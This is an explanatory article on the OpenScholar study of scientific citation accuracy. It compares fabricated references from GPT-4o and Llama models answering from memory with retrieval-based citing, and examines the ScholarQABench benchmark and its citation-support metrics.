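# How accurately OpenScholar cites scientific papers, compared with GPT-4o and other commercial language models

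## What the study compared

OpenScholar is a free, open system for answering questions about the scientific literature. It searches 45 million open-access papers for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them, with numbered citations to the passages. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, built it. In February 2026 they reported in *Nature* that OpenScholar cites about as accurately as human experts, and that GPT-4o, a commercial language model from OpenAI, invented 78–90% of its citations.

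"Citation accuracy" combines three questions: whether the cited paper exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is the right paper to cite. An answer fails on the third if, for example, it credits a method to a later article that only mentions it in passing, when the article that introduced the method could have been found. A system that cites only real papers can still do badly on the other two questions. The 78–90% figure concerns only whether the cited papers exist.

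Invented references matter because many are already in the scientific record. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Some references match no known paper because of ordinary errors, such as a garbled title, so they took the rate of unmatched references from before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone (their data stop in August, and the rest of the year is a projection). The shares ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. The invented references are spread across many papers, one or two in each, and peer review mostly misses them. When Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing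 unmatched references with their journal versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Some now have their own entries in Google Scholar, so people who check for them there will find them. A separate *Lancet* study of biomedical papers, cited alongside this audit in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and in one paper in 277 by early 2026.

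### Two ways to cite a paper

A language model can cite a paper from memory. Training on a huge body of text leaves traces of many references in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a model given only a question must rely on those traces. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, called this "closed-book question answering". They trained versions of Google's T5 model to answer trivia questions this way, and the largest, with about 11 billion parameters, performed almost as well as systems that could look things up. However, when the model was uncertain, it still produced realistic-looking answers.

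References are prone to this kind of failure because every part of one follows a pattern. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. When asked for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique, the model returned a nonexistent 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. The journal is real, Chitturi and Raghunathan have written marketing research together, and the title closely resembles that of a real paper.

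Niimi then had GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Among the 81 that corresponded to a real paper, the model's version was closer to the true record the more often the paper had been cited (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Above roughly 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the record almost word for word. The test covered only one model and one field, and the instructions asked for five papers with no explanation. The model could leave a detail such as the volume number blank if unsure, but it had little opportunity to answer "I don't know". Still, the pattern makes sense, because a famous paper's details appear thousands of times in the training text and an obscure paper's perhaps twice.

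*GhostCite* (2026), a large analysis of references generated by language models, found that the share of invented references rose steadily with the publication year given, from about 28% for 2000 to about 99% for 2025. The real papers that the models cited repeatedly were well known, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a standard method in image analysis. A literature review, however, mostly needs specialised, new papers, and a model cannot recall a paper that appeared after its training data ended.

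The other way to cite is to point to a document the model has been given. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system first searches a collection and puts the passages it finds in the model's input with the question, so that the model can write its answer from them. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which distinguishes a model's "parametric memory" (what it learned in training, stored in its parameters) from a "non-parametric memory", a searchable collection outside the model. People can read and correct this collection, and can replace it with a newer one without retraining the model.

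However, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers on the subject, point out that a standard retrieval-augmented system needs an added mechanism to tie its sentences to its sources. OpenScholar does this by numbering each passage and having the model put the number after the sentence that relies on it. The software keeps track of which paper each number refers to, so the model does not have to produce titles from memory.

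Writing from retrieved passages removes most of OpenScholar's opportunity to invent a paper, but it doesn't guarantee that a sentence agrees with the passage it cites. The model can also still draw on what it learned in training. When Ai2 released OpenScholar, Asai (2024), in *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*, warned that it might still cite from memory, and linked to an answer that cited a paper the search had not returned.

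### Publication and headline claims

Akari Asai led the work as a doctoral student at the University of Washington and later joined Ai2 as a research scientist. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who holds posts at both institutions, was the senior author. Other co-authors came from Meta and four other American universities. The team posted a preprint in November 2024, along with the code, model, data and a public demo. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version on 4 February 2026. By then more than 30,000 people had used the demo, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026).

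The published abstract, which Price (2026), in *Journal Article*, reprints in full, makes four main claims:

- OpenScholar-8B, which runs on the team's own small model of 8 billion parameters, beats GPT-4o by 6.1% and a rival literature tool, PaperQA2, by 5.5% in correctness on a task that requires several papers.
- GPT-4o "hallucinates" citations 78–90% of the time, while OpenScholar's citation accuracy is on par with human experts.
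- Giving GPT-4o OpenScholar's search and checking steps (the combination goes by the name OpenScholar-GPT-4o) improves its correctness by 12%.
- Experts preferred OpenScholar-8B's answers to answers that other experts had written 51% of the time, and OpenScholar-GPT-4o's 70% of the time. For GPT-4o alone the figure was 32%.

The preprint's abstract gives OpenScholar-8B's lead in correctness as 5% over GPT-4o and 7% over PaperQA2, while the published abstract gives 6.1% and 5.5%. This looks like a correction and not a new result, because the published margins match the preprint's own results, in which OpenScholar-8B scores 51.1 out of 100, GPT-4o 45.0 and PaperQA2 45.6. Asai was also already quoting the published margins in the launch announcement. The percentages are therefore differences in points on a 100-point scale. The 12% is also a difference in points, between scores of 57.7 and 45.0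 in the preprint.

### The systems and what each could use

The systems differed less in their language models than in what those models had to work from. The table follows the preprint.

| System | What writes the answer | What it had to work from | Citations scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, closed-book | The model itself | The question only | Yes |
| The same three with plain retrieval | The model itself | The question and the top passages from one search of OpenScholar's collection | Yes |
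| OpenScholar-8B, -70B and -GPT-4o | The team's 8B model, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o respectively | OpenScholar's full search and checking steps | Yes |
| PaperQA2 | GPT-4o | Full papers that the team downloaded for it | Yes, on multi-paper questions |
| Perplexity Pro | Perplexity's commercial service | Its own search | No |

In the closed-book condition, each model wrote an answer and listed the titles of the papers it cited. The team looked up every title and, if the paper existed, used its abstract as the cited evidence. The study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, without a search tool.

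With plain retrieval, the same models received five passages for a question that one paper could answer and ten for a question that needed several. OpenScholar's writing models received the same number. OpenScholar also reorders the candidate passages by relevance before writing a first draft. It then criticises and revises its own answer, searches again for what is missing, and checks the citations.

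PaperQA2 is a literature-review agent that uses GPT-4o to rank passages, summarise them and write the answer. Its makers had not released their collection of papers, so the OpenScholar team tested a reconstruction, running the official code on PDFs of papers found through their own search and the Semantic Scholar database. They had no access to papers behind paywalls, and they acknowledge that this may have lowered PaperQA2's scores.

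Perplexity Pro, a paid search-and-answer service, had no API, so the team collected its answers by automating a web browser. They could not get the text behind its citations this way, so they could grade its answers for correctness but could not grade its citations.

GPT-4o is the only commercial model whose closed-book citations, meaning those produced from memory without retrieved documents, were scored in the study. Meta's two Llama models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. PaperQA2 uses a commercial model but gives it documents to work from. News coverage that cites this study to say commercial chatbots invent most of their references is therefore relying on results from one version of one company's model, answering from memory.

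The table also includes GPT-4o closed-book, with plain retrieval, and inside OpenScholar. The writing model is the same in all three rows, and only its access to papers and the steps around it change. These rows are a much better guide to how retrieval affects citations than the headline comparison of OpenScholar-8B with closed-book GPT-4o, which differ in model, training and access to papers.

### The questions: ScholarQABench

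The team tested these systems on ScholarQABench, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with rules for marking the answers) that it assembled from seven datasets. Three are older datasets with questions that can be answered from a single paper. The team wrote the other four, whose questions require several papers.

| Set | Field | Questions | What experts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Biomedicine | 208 | Claims marked true or false |
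| PubMedQA | Biomedicine | 843 | Yes or no answers |
| QASA | Computer science | 1,375 | Written answers |
| ScholarQA-CS | Computer science | 100 | Questions and marking rubrics |
| ScholarQA-Bio | Biomedicine | 1,451 | Questions only |
| ScholarQA-Neuro | Neuroscience | 1,308 | Questions only |
| ScholarQA-Multi | Computer science, physics, biomedicine | 108 | Questions and written answers with citations |

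The 2,967 expert-written questions mentioned in the abstract are the total across the four new sets. The abstract's "208 long-form answers" appear to be the 108 written answers in ScholarQA-Multi plus the 100 rubrics in ScholarQA-CS, which list what an answer should contain.

For SciFact and PubMedQA, the team removed the abstracts that came with the questions so that each system had to find the evidence itself.

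Six experts with doctorates wrote the two biggest new sets, ScholarQA-Bio and ScholarQA-Neuro. Each expert picked papers from their own area and wrote broad questions that the papers' authors might have had while reading up, for instance about the molecular mechanisms by which chronic inflammation contributes to colon cancer. They were told not to worry about whether an answer existed. The two sets contain 2,759 questions, 93% of the new material, and have no reference answers because of the cost of writing them. The team could therefore score only the citations, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

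ScholarQA-CS has questions from computer scientists with doctorates. For each question, two other experts spent most of an hour searching the literature and listed the ingredients of a good answer, 4.4 on average, which they sorted into essential and nice to have. They could revise the list after reading answers from four AI services, including GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro. An OpenAI model graded the answers. The ingredients count for 60% of the score and general qualities for 40%, including whether an answer has citations and quotes from its sources. The team notes that systems that don't provide citations and quotes tend to score low even when they do fairly well on everything else.

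The 6.1% lead over GPT-4o in correctness comes from these 100 questions. Part of the score is for citing and quoting, which is easier for a system that has passages to draw on than for a model working from memory. The totals don't show how much of the lead this explains.

ScholarQA-Multi is the only new dataset with full answers written by people, and the expert preferences reported in the abstract are based on its 108 questions. Doctoral students and researchers with at least three years' experience wrote the questions and answers, taking an average of 56 minutes apiece. They could use Google and academic search engines but no language models, and for every citation they had to copy out the paragraph that supported their sentence. Their instructions were to ask about the most recent literature, which is a reasonable thing to want from a research assistant but also where a model that cites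 from memory is weakest.

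## How often the cited papers exist

In *OpenScholar*, the study's preprint, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) looked up every title that GPT-4o and the two Llama models listed when answering from memory. They counted a citation as fabricated if they found no such paper. The table gives each model's averages per answer.

| Model | Computer science: cited papers that did not exist | Biomedicine: cited papers that did not exist |
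|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B | 0 of 9.65 (0%) | 0 of 6.25 (0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, closed-book | 4.79 of 5.20 (92.1%) | 5.46 of 5.58 (97.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, closed-book | 4.78 of 6.14 (78.1%) | 6.74 of 6.98 (96.6%) |
| GPT-4o, closed-book | 4.52 of 5.74 (78.7%) | 4.97 of 5.24 (94.8%) |

GPT-4o's computer science answers cited an average of about 1.2 real papers each. Its biomedical answers averaged 0.27, or roughly one real paper for every four answers. Most of these papers did not support the answers that cited them, so GPT-4o's citation F1, the study's main score for support, was below 1 out of 100 on every dataset.

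The Llama models also invented papers, and the 70B model did about as well as GPT-4o in both fields. A bigger model doesn't reliably solve the problem, since the 70B model invented fewer computer science papers than the 8B model but about as many in biomedicine. The table doesn't give the number of answers behind each average, so differences of a point or two mean little.

A GPT-4o answer in either field would list five or six references, and nothing in their form would show which one, if any, was real. A working DOI (permanent article identifier) doesn't prove that a reference is real either. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, studied GPT-4o's references on mental health. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 invented papers, and 21 of these led to real articles about something else. Chatbots are also unreliable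 at checking references. *GhostCite* tested 13 models with online search on 100 references, half of them valid. On average, the models judged 38% correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The rates in the table may be a little too high, because a citation can give the wrong title for a real paper. The preprint's description of the lookup doesn't specify the database or how closely titles had to match. *GhostCite* gives the example of a 2021 conference paper that cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane. They published such a paper at the venue given, but under a much longer title. A Google Scholar search for the short title finds nothing, so a strict lookup would count the paper as invented.

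Other audits give some idea of how often automatic checks reject real references. The *GhostCite* team checked by hand 400 model-written references that their software had rejected and found that 392 were invalid. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) had a model with web search recheck 75 references that an automatic lookup had classed as fabricated, and 8 turned out to be real. If the OpenScholar team's lookup made mistakes as often as Naser's did, GPT-4o's true fabrication rates would still be about 70% in computer science and 85% in biomedicine.

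### The 78–90% range

The study's best-known figure, from the preprint's abstract, is that GPT-4o invents citations 78–90% of the time. That doesn't match this table, which lists GPT-4o at 94.8% in biomedicine. The text accompanying the table gives a wider range of 78–98% for the closed-book models together, which fits the table's lowest and highest rates of 78.1% and 97.6%.

Both ranges are also in the *Nature* version, judging by the passages that Times Higher Education quotes. The reason for the mismatch is unclear. For GPT-4o alone, the table's separate rates for the two fields are more informative than the headline range, although they come from the preprint. They are also shares of the papers cited, whereas "78–90% of the time" could mean a share of answers.

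### Why language models invent papers

A paper's title is nearly arbitrary, so someone who knows that a team tested a certain drug on a certain tumour in 2019 can't work out what the team called its paper. A model has to have learned the title from its training text, and it learns well only what that text repeats.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a model will err on facts that follow no pattern. The bound depends on the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training data. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many items in a sample turn up only once, many others probably didn't turn up at all. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give an example. If half the facts of some kind occur only once in the training data,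 a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in that data would invent about half of its statements of that kind. The model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but in the OpenScholar test, models were asked for a list of titles.

By this argument, though, models should invent references fairly rarely, because a paper's title usually appears in several places, such as databases and the reference lists of other papers. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented titles are not statistically inevitable.

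One reason language models so often cite papers that don't exist is that most real papers are obscure. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, collected 1.92 million papers from many fields. The median paper had seven citations, and 37% had two or fewer. They gave GPT-4o and two other models the titles and years of 9,108 of these papers and asked who wrote them. The error rate was above 98% for the least cited papers and fell below 37% for the most cited. Recalling who wrote a paper is a different task from producing its title, but it relies on the same kind of memory. The result also fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1's references were more accurate for more highly cited papers.

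Zhong and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, in which the models only had to recognise the right authors. They concluded that the models had often learned the information but couldn't recall it unaided. That would explain how invented references can be common even though they aren't statistically inevitable. It also supports Kalai and Vempala's suggestion to have the model consult a database while it writes. They argue that this is worthwhile even if the database contains only what was in the training data.

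When a model can't recall a real paper, it makes up a plausible reference from familiar parts, as GPT-4.1 did with its nonexistent marketing article. The journal is often the most convincing part. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that only 2% of the articles ChatGPT invented were attributed to journals that don't exist.

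Whether the prompt asks for references also matters. Naser gave ten models the same topics with and without a request for references. None of the 3,030 answers without the request contained a formal citation, so these models invented papers only when asked for references.

It is less clear why biomedicine fared worse than computer science in the OpenScholar study. Naser also found a higher share of invented references in biomedical research (39.4%) than in language processing and AI (26.6%), and suggests that the training data cover the two fields unequally. This is plausible because AI papers are mostly free to read and widely discussed online, while many biomedical papers are behind paywalls. For every model Naser tested, at least 77% of the real papers it cited were open access.

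However, biomedicine may be too broad a category to explain much. In *GhostCite*, average fabrication rates across 40 branches of computer science ranged from 29% for language processing to 80% for digital libraries, a spread three times as wide as GPT-4o's gap between computer science and biomedicine. Some of GPT-4o's gap may also be due to the questions, since ScholarQABench's biomedical and computer science questions came from different experts following different instructions.

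### Why OpenScholar's rate is zero

The team built OpenScholar-8B from Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the highest fabrication rates in the table. OpenScholar-8B's rates are exactly zero because of how the system cites papers. Further training might have lowered Llama's rates, but it would be very surprising if training alone had brought them to zero.

Asai and colleagues write OpenScholar's basic process as *y*, **C** = *G*(*x*, *R*(*x*, **D**)), where *x* is the question and **D** is the collection of papers. The search, *R*, retrieves passages from the collection for the question. The writing model, *G*, uses the question and those passages to produce the answer, *y*, with its citations, **C**. Each citation corresponds to one of the retrieved passages, which come from existing papers, so every paper that OpenScholar can cite in this way exists.

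Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a strict version of this approach that academic search tools can use. The model cites a passage by writing its identifier, which ordinary software then replaces with the full reference. The software first checks that the search returned that passage, so it catches any identifier that doesn't exist.

The approach also needs a collection free of invented papers. Tay, a librarian, points out that this is hard to guarantee on the open web, where real articles cite papers that don't exist. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find one of these nonexistent papers, it replied that the paper existed and linked to the web page of another article that had cited it. OpenScholar is less exposed to this problem. Besides its own collection, it searches Semantic Scholar. As far as Tay can tell, Semantic Scholar lists a reference only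 if it matches a paper in the index. OpenScholar's web search covers only academic sites such as PubMed.

The zero is therefore better evidence that the numbering works than that OpenScholar-8B is good at citing. The model could still invent a reference by writing a title from memory mid-sentence, a risk that Asai acknowledged at the launch.

OpenScholar can still cite a real paper for a claim that the paper doesn't support. Suppose a passage reports that a compound shrank tumours in mice, and OpenScholar cites it for a sentence about patients. The citation would mislead the reader even though the paper exists. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that OpenScholar's answers can contain unsupported information, particularly when the 8B model writes them. Tay notes that the papers that exist also include retracted articles and the products of paper mills (businesses that sell fake research).

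### Memory against lookup

The comparison favors OpenScholar, which could look papers up while GPT-4o had to cite from memory, so OpenScholar's better result is not surprising. Tay likens a chatbot without search to a person who has to cite papers without checking whether they remember them correctly. Few researchers would do well under those conditions, and the experts who wrote answers for ScholarQABench didn't have to work that way.

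We can tell almost nothing from the fabrication table about whether GPT-4o or OpenScholar-8B is better at handling evidence, because only OpenScholar-8B had retrieved papers to work from.

But the closed-book condition still matters if people use chatbots with search turned off, and there are signs that many have. In the *GhostCite* survey of researchers, which had 94 valid responses, 87.2% used AI tools in their work and 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them. Neither figure measures how many people rely on a chatbot with search turned off, so this evidence is only indirect.

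Invented references in published papers are indirect evidence that language models make up citations. The audit that found them in one biomedical paper in 277 counted 4,406 in 2,810 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers. Invented references rose most sharply in mid-2024, soon after the release of the version of GPT-4o that the OpenScholar team tested. Some may have come from chatbots with web search, since *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that these invent references too.

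The study also tested GPT-4o with passages retrieved from OpenScholar's collection, which raised its citation F1 from almost nothing to between 22 and 74, depending on the dataset. The fabrication table doesn't include this condition, but GPT-4o was then citing numbered passages, just as OpenScholar-8B does, so its fabrication rate should also have been at or near zero. If so, the drop from 94.8% to zero in biomedicine comes from giving a model passages to cite, and almost any competent model would show it. The benefit of OpenScholar's extra steps and special training would then have to be shown on other measures.

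### How much the question matters

The rate at which a model citing from memory invents references also varies greatly with what it has to cite. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short papers on 42 topics and searched for all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. The OpenScholar team found higher rates, 79% and 95%, for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released more than a year after GPT-4.

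GPT-4o was probably not so much worse at remembering papers. Walters and Wilder chose topics typical of first-year university essays, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the health effects of e-cigarettes. They asked for at least five scholarly sources but not for recent ones, so the models could cite famous works, including books, which made up almost a third of GPT-4's references. GPT-4 invented 8% of the books it cited, 18% of the articles and 70% of the book chapters.

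Walters and Wilder also used a looser test than a strict title lookup. They counted a reference as real if its title and authors nearly matched those of an actual work, and they browsed the journal issue before declaring an article fabricated. This probably accounts for some of the difference, but the rechecks in other audits suggest that it accounts for about ten points at most.

Results for GPT-4o vary just as widely. In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues had it write six literature reviews on mental disorders, with at least 20 references each, preferably from the last ten years. It invented 19.9% of the 176 references. In biomedicine, a field close to mental health, the OpenScholar team found that it invented 94.8%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* summarises a study by Algaba and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references for 10,000 papers from many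 disciplines. Only 40–50% of the references existed, and about 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their fields.

| Study | Model | What the references were for | Did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reviews on depression | 6% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | Essays on broad topics | 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reviews on binge eating and body dysmorphic disorders | 28–29% |
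| Algaba and colleagues | GPT-4o | Existing papers from many disciplines | 50–60% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | Essays on broad topics | 55% |
| Asai and colleagues | GPT-4o | Literature questions in computer science | 78.7% |
| Asai and colleagues | GPT-4o | Literature questions in biomedicine | 94.8% |

These studies differ in too many ways for the table to serve as a ranking. For instance, Linardon and colleagues don't say in their methods whether ChatGPT could search the web, which might have lowered the rate of invented references. Comparisons within their study are safer, because the model and the checking stayed the same. GPT-4o's rate of invented references was about five times as high for the two less-studied disorders as for depression. For binge eating disorder, the rate was 17% in a general overview and 46% in a review of digital treatments.

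Models also invent a larger share of their references when asked for recent work. All ten models that Naser tested did so when asked for "recent and influential" references rather than "seminal and foundational" ones. The OpenScholar questions present both difficulties, because they are specialised and, as Asai and colleagues describe the task, require up-to-date literature. The rates for newer models show a similar spread. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that ChatGPT-5 invented 7% of its references on orthopaedic guidelines. *Zero hallucinated citations*, in which Koellinger and Ugot test their own competing product, reports 59% for GPT-5.2 on 100 ScholarQABench questions.

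## Whether the cited passages support the claims

OpenScholar-8B cited only real papers in the fabrication test, but a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it. Asai and colleagues measured support separately, for every system whose citations they could collect. A language model, rather than a person, compared each sentence with the text it cited, and the team used the results to calculate citation recall, precision and F1. The claim that OpenScholar cites as accurately as human experts is based entirely on these scores.

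### Recall, precision and F1

The definitions come from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). Schreieder and colleagues counted 12 papers that reused its evaluation framework.

Gao and colleagues split an answer into sentences. Each sentence *s* cites a set of passages *C*, which may be empty. A judge, φ, takes a text and a sentence and returns 1 if the text fully supports the sentence and 0 otherwise.

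*Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations support. For a single sentence:

recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0.

The judge receives all the passages in *C* joined into one text, so two passages can together support a sentence. An answer's recall is the average over its sentences.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their sentence and aren't superfluous. A citation *c* is superfluous if the passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without *c*:

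φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't superfluous, and 0 otherwise. An answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

Under this definition, if two papers each support the whole sentence, both citations count, even though one would have been enough. Gao and colleagues allowed this redundancy because people often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice. Both citations also count if each passage supports half of the sentence, because neither is enough alone.

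*Citation F1* combines the two scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A system that gives a supporting citation for one sentence and leaves the rest of its answer uncited can have perfect precision, but its F1 will be low because its recall is low.

Here is an invented answer of five sentences about an invented drug:

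| Sentence | Cited passages | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X lowered blood pressure in a trial of 300 adults. | A, which reports this result | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The people in that trial reported only a few, mild side effects. | None | No | – |
| The drug relaxes the muscle in the walls of the arteries. | B, which explains this, and C, which only gives the drug's price | Yes | 1 of 2 |
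| The effect on blood pressure lasts for at least a year. | D, which followed patients for eight weeks | No | 0 of 1 |
| High blood pressure is a major cause of strokes and heart attacks. | None | No | – |

Two of the five sentences have support, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. Two of the four citations count, so precision is 2/4, or 50%. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9, which is about 0.44, or 44 on the study's scale of 0 to 100.

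Each sentence is scored as either fully supported or unsupported. Suppose the first sentence had said "300 adults in five countries" and passage A didn't mention the countries. The sentence would then count as unsupported and its citation would earn no credit. Recall would fall to 1/5 and precision to 1/4, which would halve F1 to 22.

If a paper is wrong and a sentence reports it faithfully, the citation still counts as good, so a high score doesn't mean that the answer is true. The score also doesn't depend on whether a better paper was available.

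### The attribution judge

Gao and colleagues used a model called TRUE as their judge. Asai and colleagues kept the formulas but used a different judge, attrscore-flan-t5-xl, a model of about 3 billion parameters. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, made it by giving Google's FLAN-T5 further training. It assigns one of three labels:

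- *Attributable*: the reference fully supports the statement.
- *Extrapolatory*: the reference doesn't contain enough information to support the statement.
- *Contradictory*: the statement conflicts with the reference.

In one of their examples of a contradiction, an answer gives Germany's 2020 unemployment rate as 4.31% but cites a page that gives 3.81%. In an extrapolatory example, an answer gives a petrol price for California but cites an article that reports only the national average.

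Koellinger and Ugot, who used the study's public scoring script, report that only citations labelled "attributable" count as support in the OpenScholar scores. A citation that contradicts its sentence therefore lowers the score no more than an irrelevant one does, although the contradiction is probably a more serious problem for readers.

Yue and colleagues had little real data on good and bad citations, so they adapted data from related tasks: question answering, fact-checking, detecting errors in summaries, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some of it was scientific, including claims from the SciFact dataset, which ScholarQABench also uses. They made many of the bad examples artificially, for instance by swapping the right answer for a wrong one, and warn that such errors may be simpler than real ones.

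In the OpenScholar study, the judge's prompt contains a claim and a reference but not the rest of the answer. Asai and colleagues score answers sentence by sentence and discard any sentence under 50 characters, because these are often headings. They describe no other filter, so an opening remark or a transition of 50 characters or more presumably counts as a sentence that needs a citation.

### GPT-4o's score from memory

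On the four sets of questions that require several papers, closed-book GPT-4o's citation F1 was close to zero:

| Question set | GPT-4o, closed-book | OpenScholar-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS | 0.1 | 47.9 |
| ScholarQA-Multi | 0.7 | 42.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bio | 0.2 | 50.8 |
| ScholarQA-Neuro | 0.1 | 56.8 |

Most of this gap follows from the invented papers, which have no text that could support anything.

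GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage on the few real papers it cited. The scoring script described in Ecosyste.ms' *ScholarQABench* (2024) takes each answer together with the text of its citations. That text was only the abstract for GPT-4o, but for OpenScholar it was the retrieved passages the model had been given when writing, which can come from anywhere in a paper. If GPT-4o correctly cited a paper for a detail in its methods section, the judge would probably have found no support in the abstract.

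This was unfair to GPT-4o, but it can't explain much of the gap. Even if the full text of every real paper GPT-4o cited had supported its sentence, its precision would have been about 21 in computer science and 5 in biomedicine, still far below OpenScholar-8B's, because the other papers it cited didn't exist. These limits are rough because an answer can cite the same paper several times.

GPT-4o's scores are still surprisingly low. If a fifth of the computer science papers it cited were real, an F1 of 0.1 means that hardly any of those counted as support. Models tend to recall well-known papers, whose abstracts should support at least some of the sentences that cite them. The citation format may be part of the reason. The closed-book models supplied a list of titles, and a title can't count as support unless a sentence refers to it by number. This is only a guess, though, because the preprint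 says that all systems produced reference numbers.

### "On par with human experts"

The preprint has detailed figures comparing the systems with experts on the 108 ScholarQA-Multi questions. The team scored the experts' answers with the same automatic method as the systems' answers.

| Who wrote the answers | Precision | Recall | F1 | Papers cited per answer | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
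| Experts | 44.4 | 41.5 | 42.9 | 6.0 | 290 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 42.5 | 43.2 | 42.8 | 21.6 | 579 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 38.0 | 37.1 | 37.5 | 9.8 | 716 |
| GPT-4o, closed-book | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 281 |

The preprint doesn't give an F1 for the experts, but their precision and recall imply the figure in the table.

So "on par" means that OpenScholar-8B and the experts both scored about 43 out of 100. At least by this measure, OpenScholar's citations are far from always right.

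The claim also depends on the version of OpenScholar. OpenScholar-GPT-4o scored about five points below the experts, although it is the version whose answers other experts liked best. OpenScholar-70B scored 54.7 on the same questions, about 12 points above the experts. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there were only 108 questions and 12 people writing the answers. The other multi-paper sets have no expert citations to compare with, and OpenScholar-8B scored higher on all of them than on this one.

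Equal percentages can also mean different amounts of work for a reader. A typical OpenScholar-8B answer cited 22 papers, while a typical expert answer cited 6. If OpenScholar-8B's failures were spread evenly over the papers it cited, about 12 of the 22 would fail the test, compared with about 3 of the experts' 6. Someone checking the OpenScholar-8B answer would have more good citations to use but also many more bad ones to find.

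Scores this low are common for AI systems, but it is more surprising that experts also received them. Gao and colleagues tested models on everyday "why" and "how" questions and found that about half of the sentences written by the best models lacked full support. Yue and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which people checked AI search engines such as Bing's and found that the citations fully supported only 52% of statements.

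### Poor citing or a strict measure

Taken literally, the experts' precision of 44.4 means that more than half of their citations failed to support the sentence or were superfluous. That is hard to believe, because the experts had picked out a supporting paragraph for every citation. Some of them were probably careless, but a failure rate above 50% suggests that the measure is too strict.

Asai and colleagues think the scoring may be too strict. They found that sentences without their own citation are often supported by a citation in a neighbouring sentence, which the scoring ignores. In the invented example above, passage A might well say that side effects were mild, and most scientists wouldn't repeat the citation in the sentence about side effects, but that sentence would still count as unsupported.

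One of the expert answers in the preprint shows how much this can matter. The question is how to cool the motion of levitated nanoparticles, tiny particles that physicists hold in place with light. Only 6 of the answer's 13 sentences have citations, so its recall could be no higher than 6/13, or 46%, even if every citation were perfect. Several of the other seven sentences explain a method that the previous sentence introduced with a citation. For example, the expert cites a paper for cooling in an optical cavity and then spends two sentences on how the laser and the cavity take energy out of the particle. The expert who graded the answer still gave it full marks for organisation and relevance and four out of five for coverage.

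However, missing citations can't be the whole explanation. They lower recall without affecting precision, which is averaged only over the citations that are present. If missing citations were the main problem, the experts' precision would be much higher than their recall, but it is only three points higher. Asai and colleagues suggest that neighbouring citations may make both scores too strict, but by their own definitions this affects only recall, so something else must be lowering precision.

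The all-or-nothing rule probably accounts for part of it. Experts often put several facts into one sentence, and a paragraph copied from a paper may support all but one of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can't recognise partial support and so gives lower precision scores than people do.

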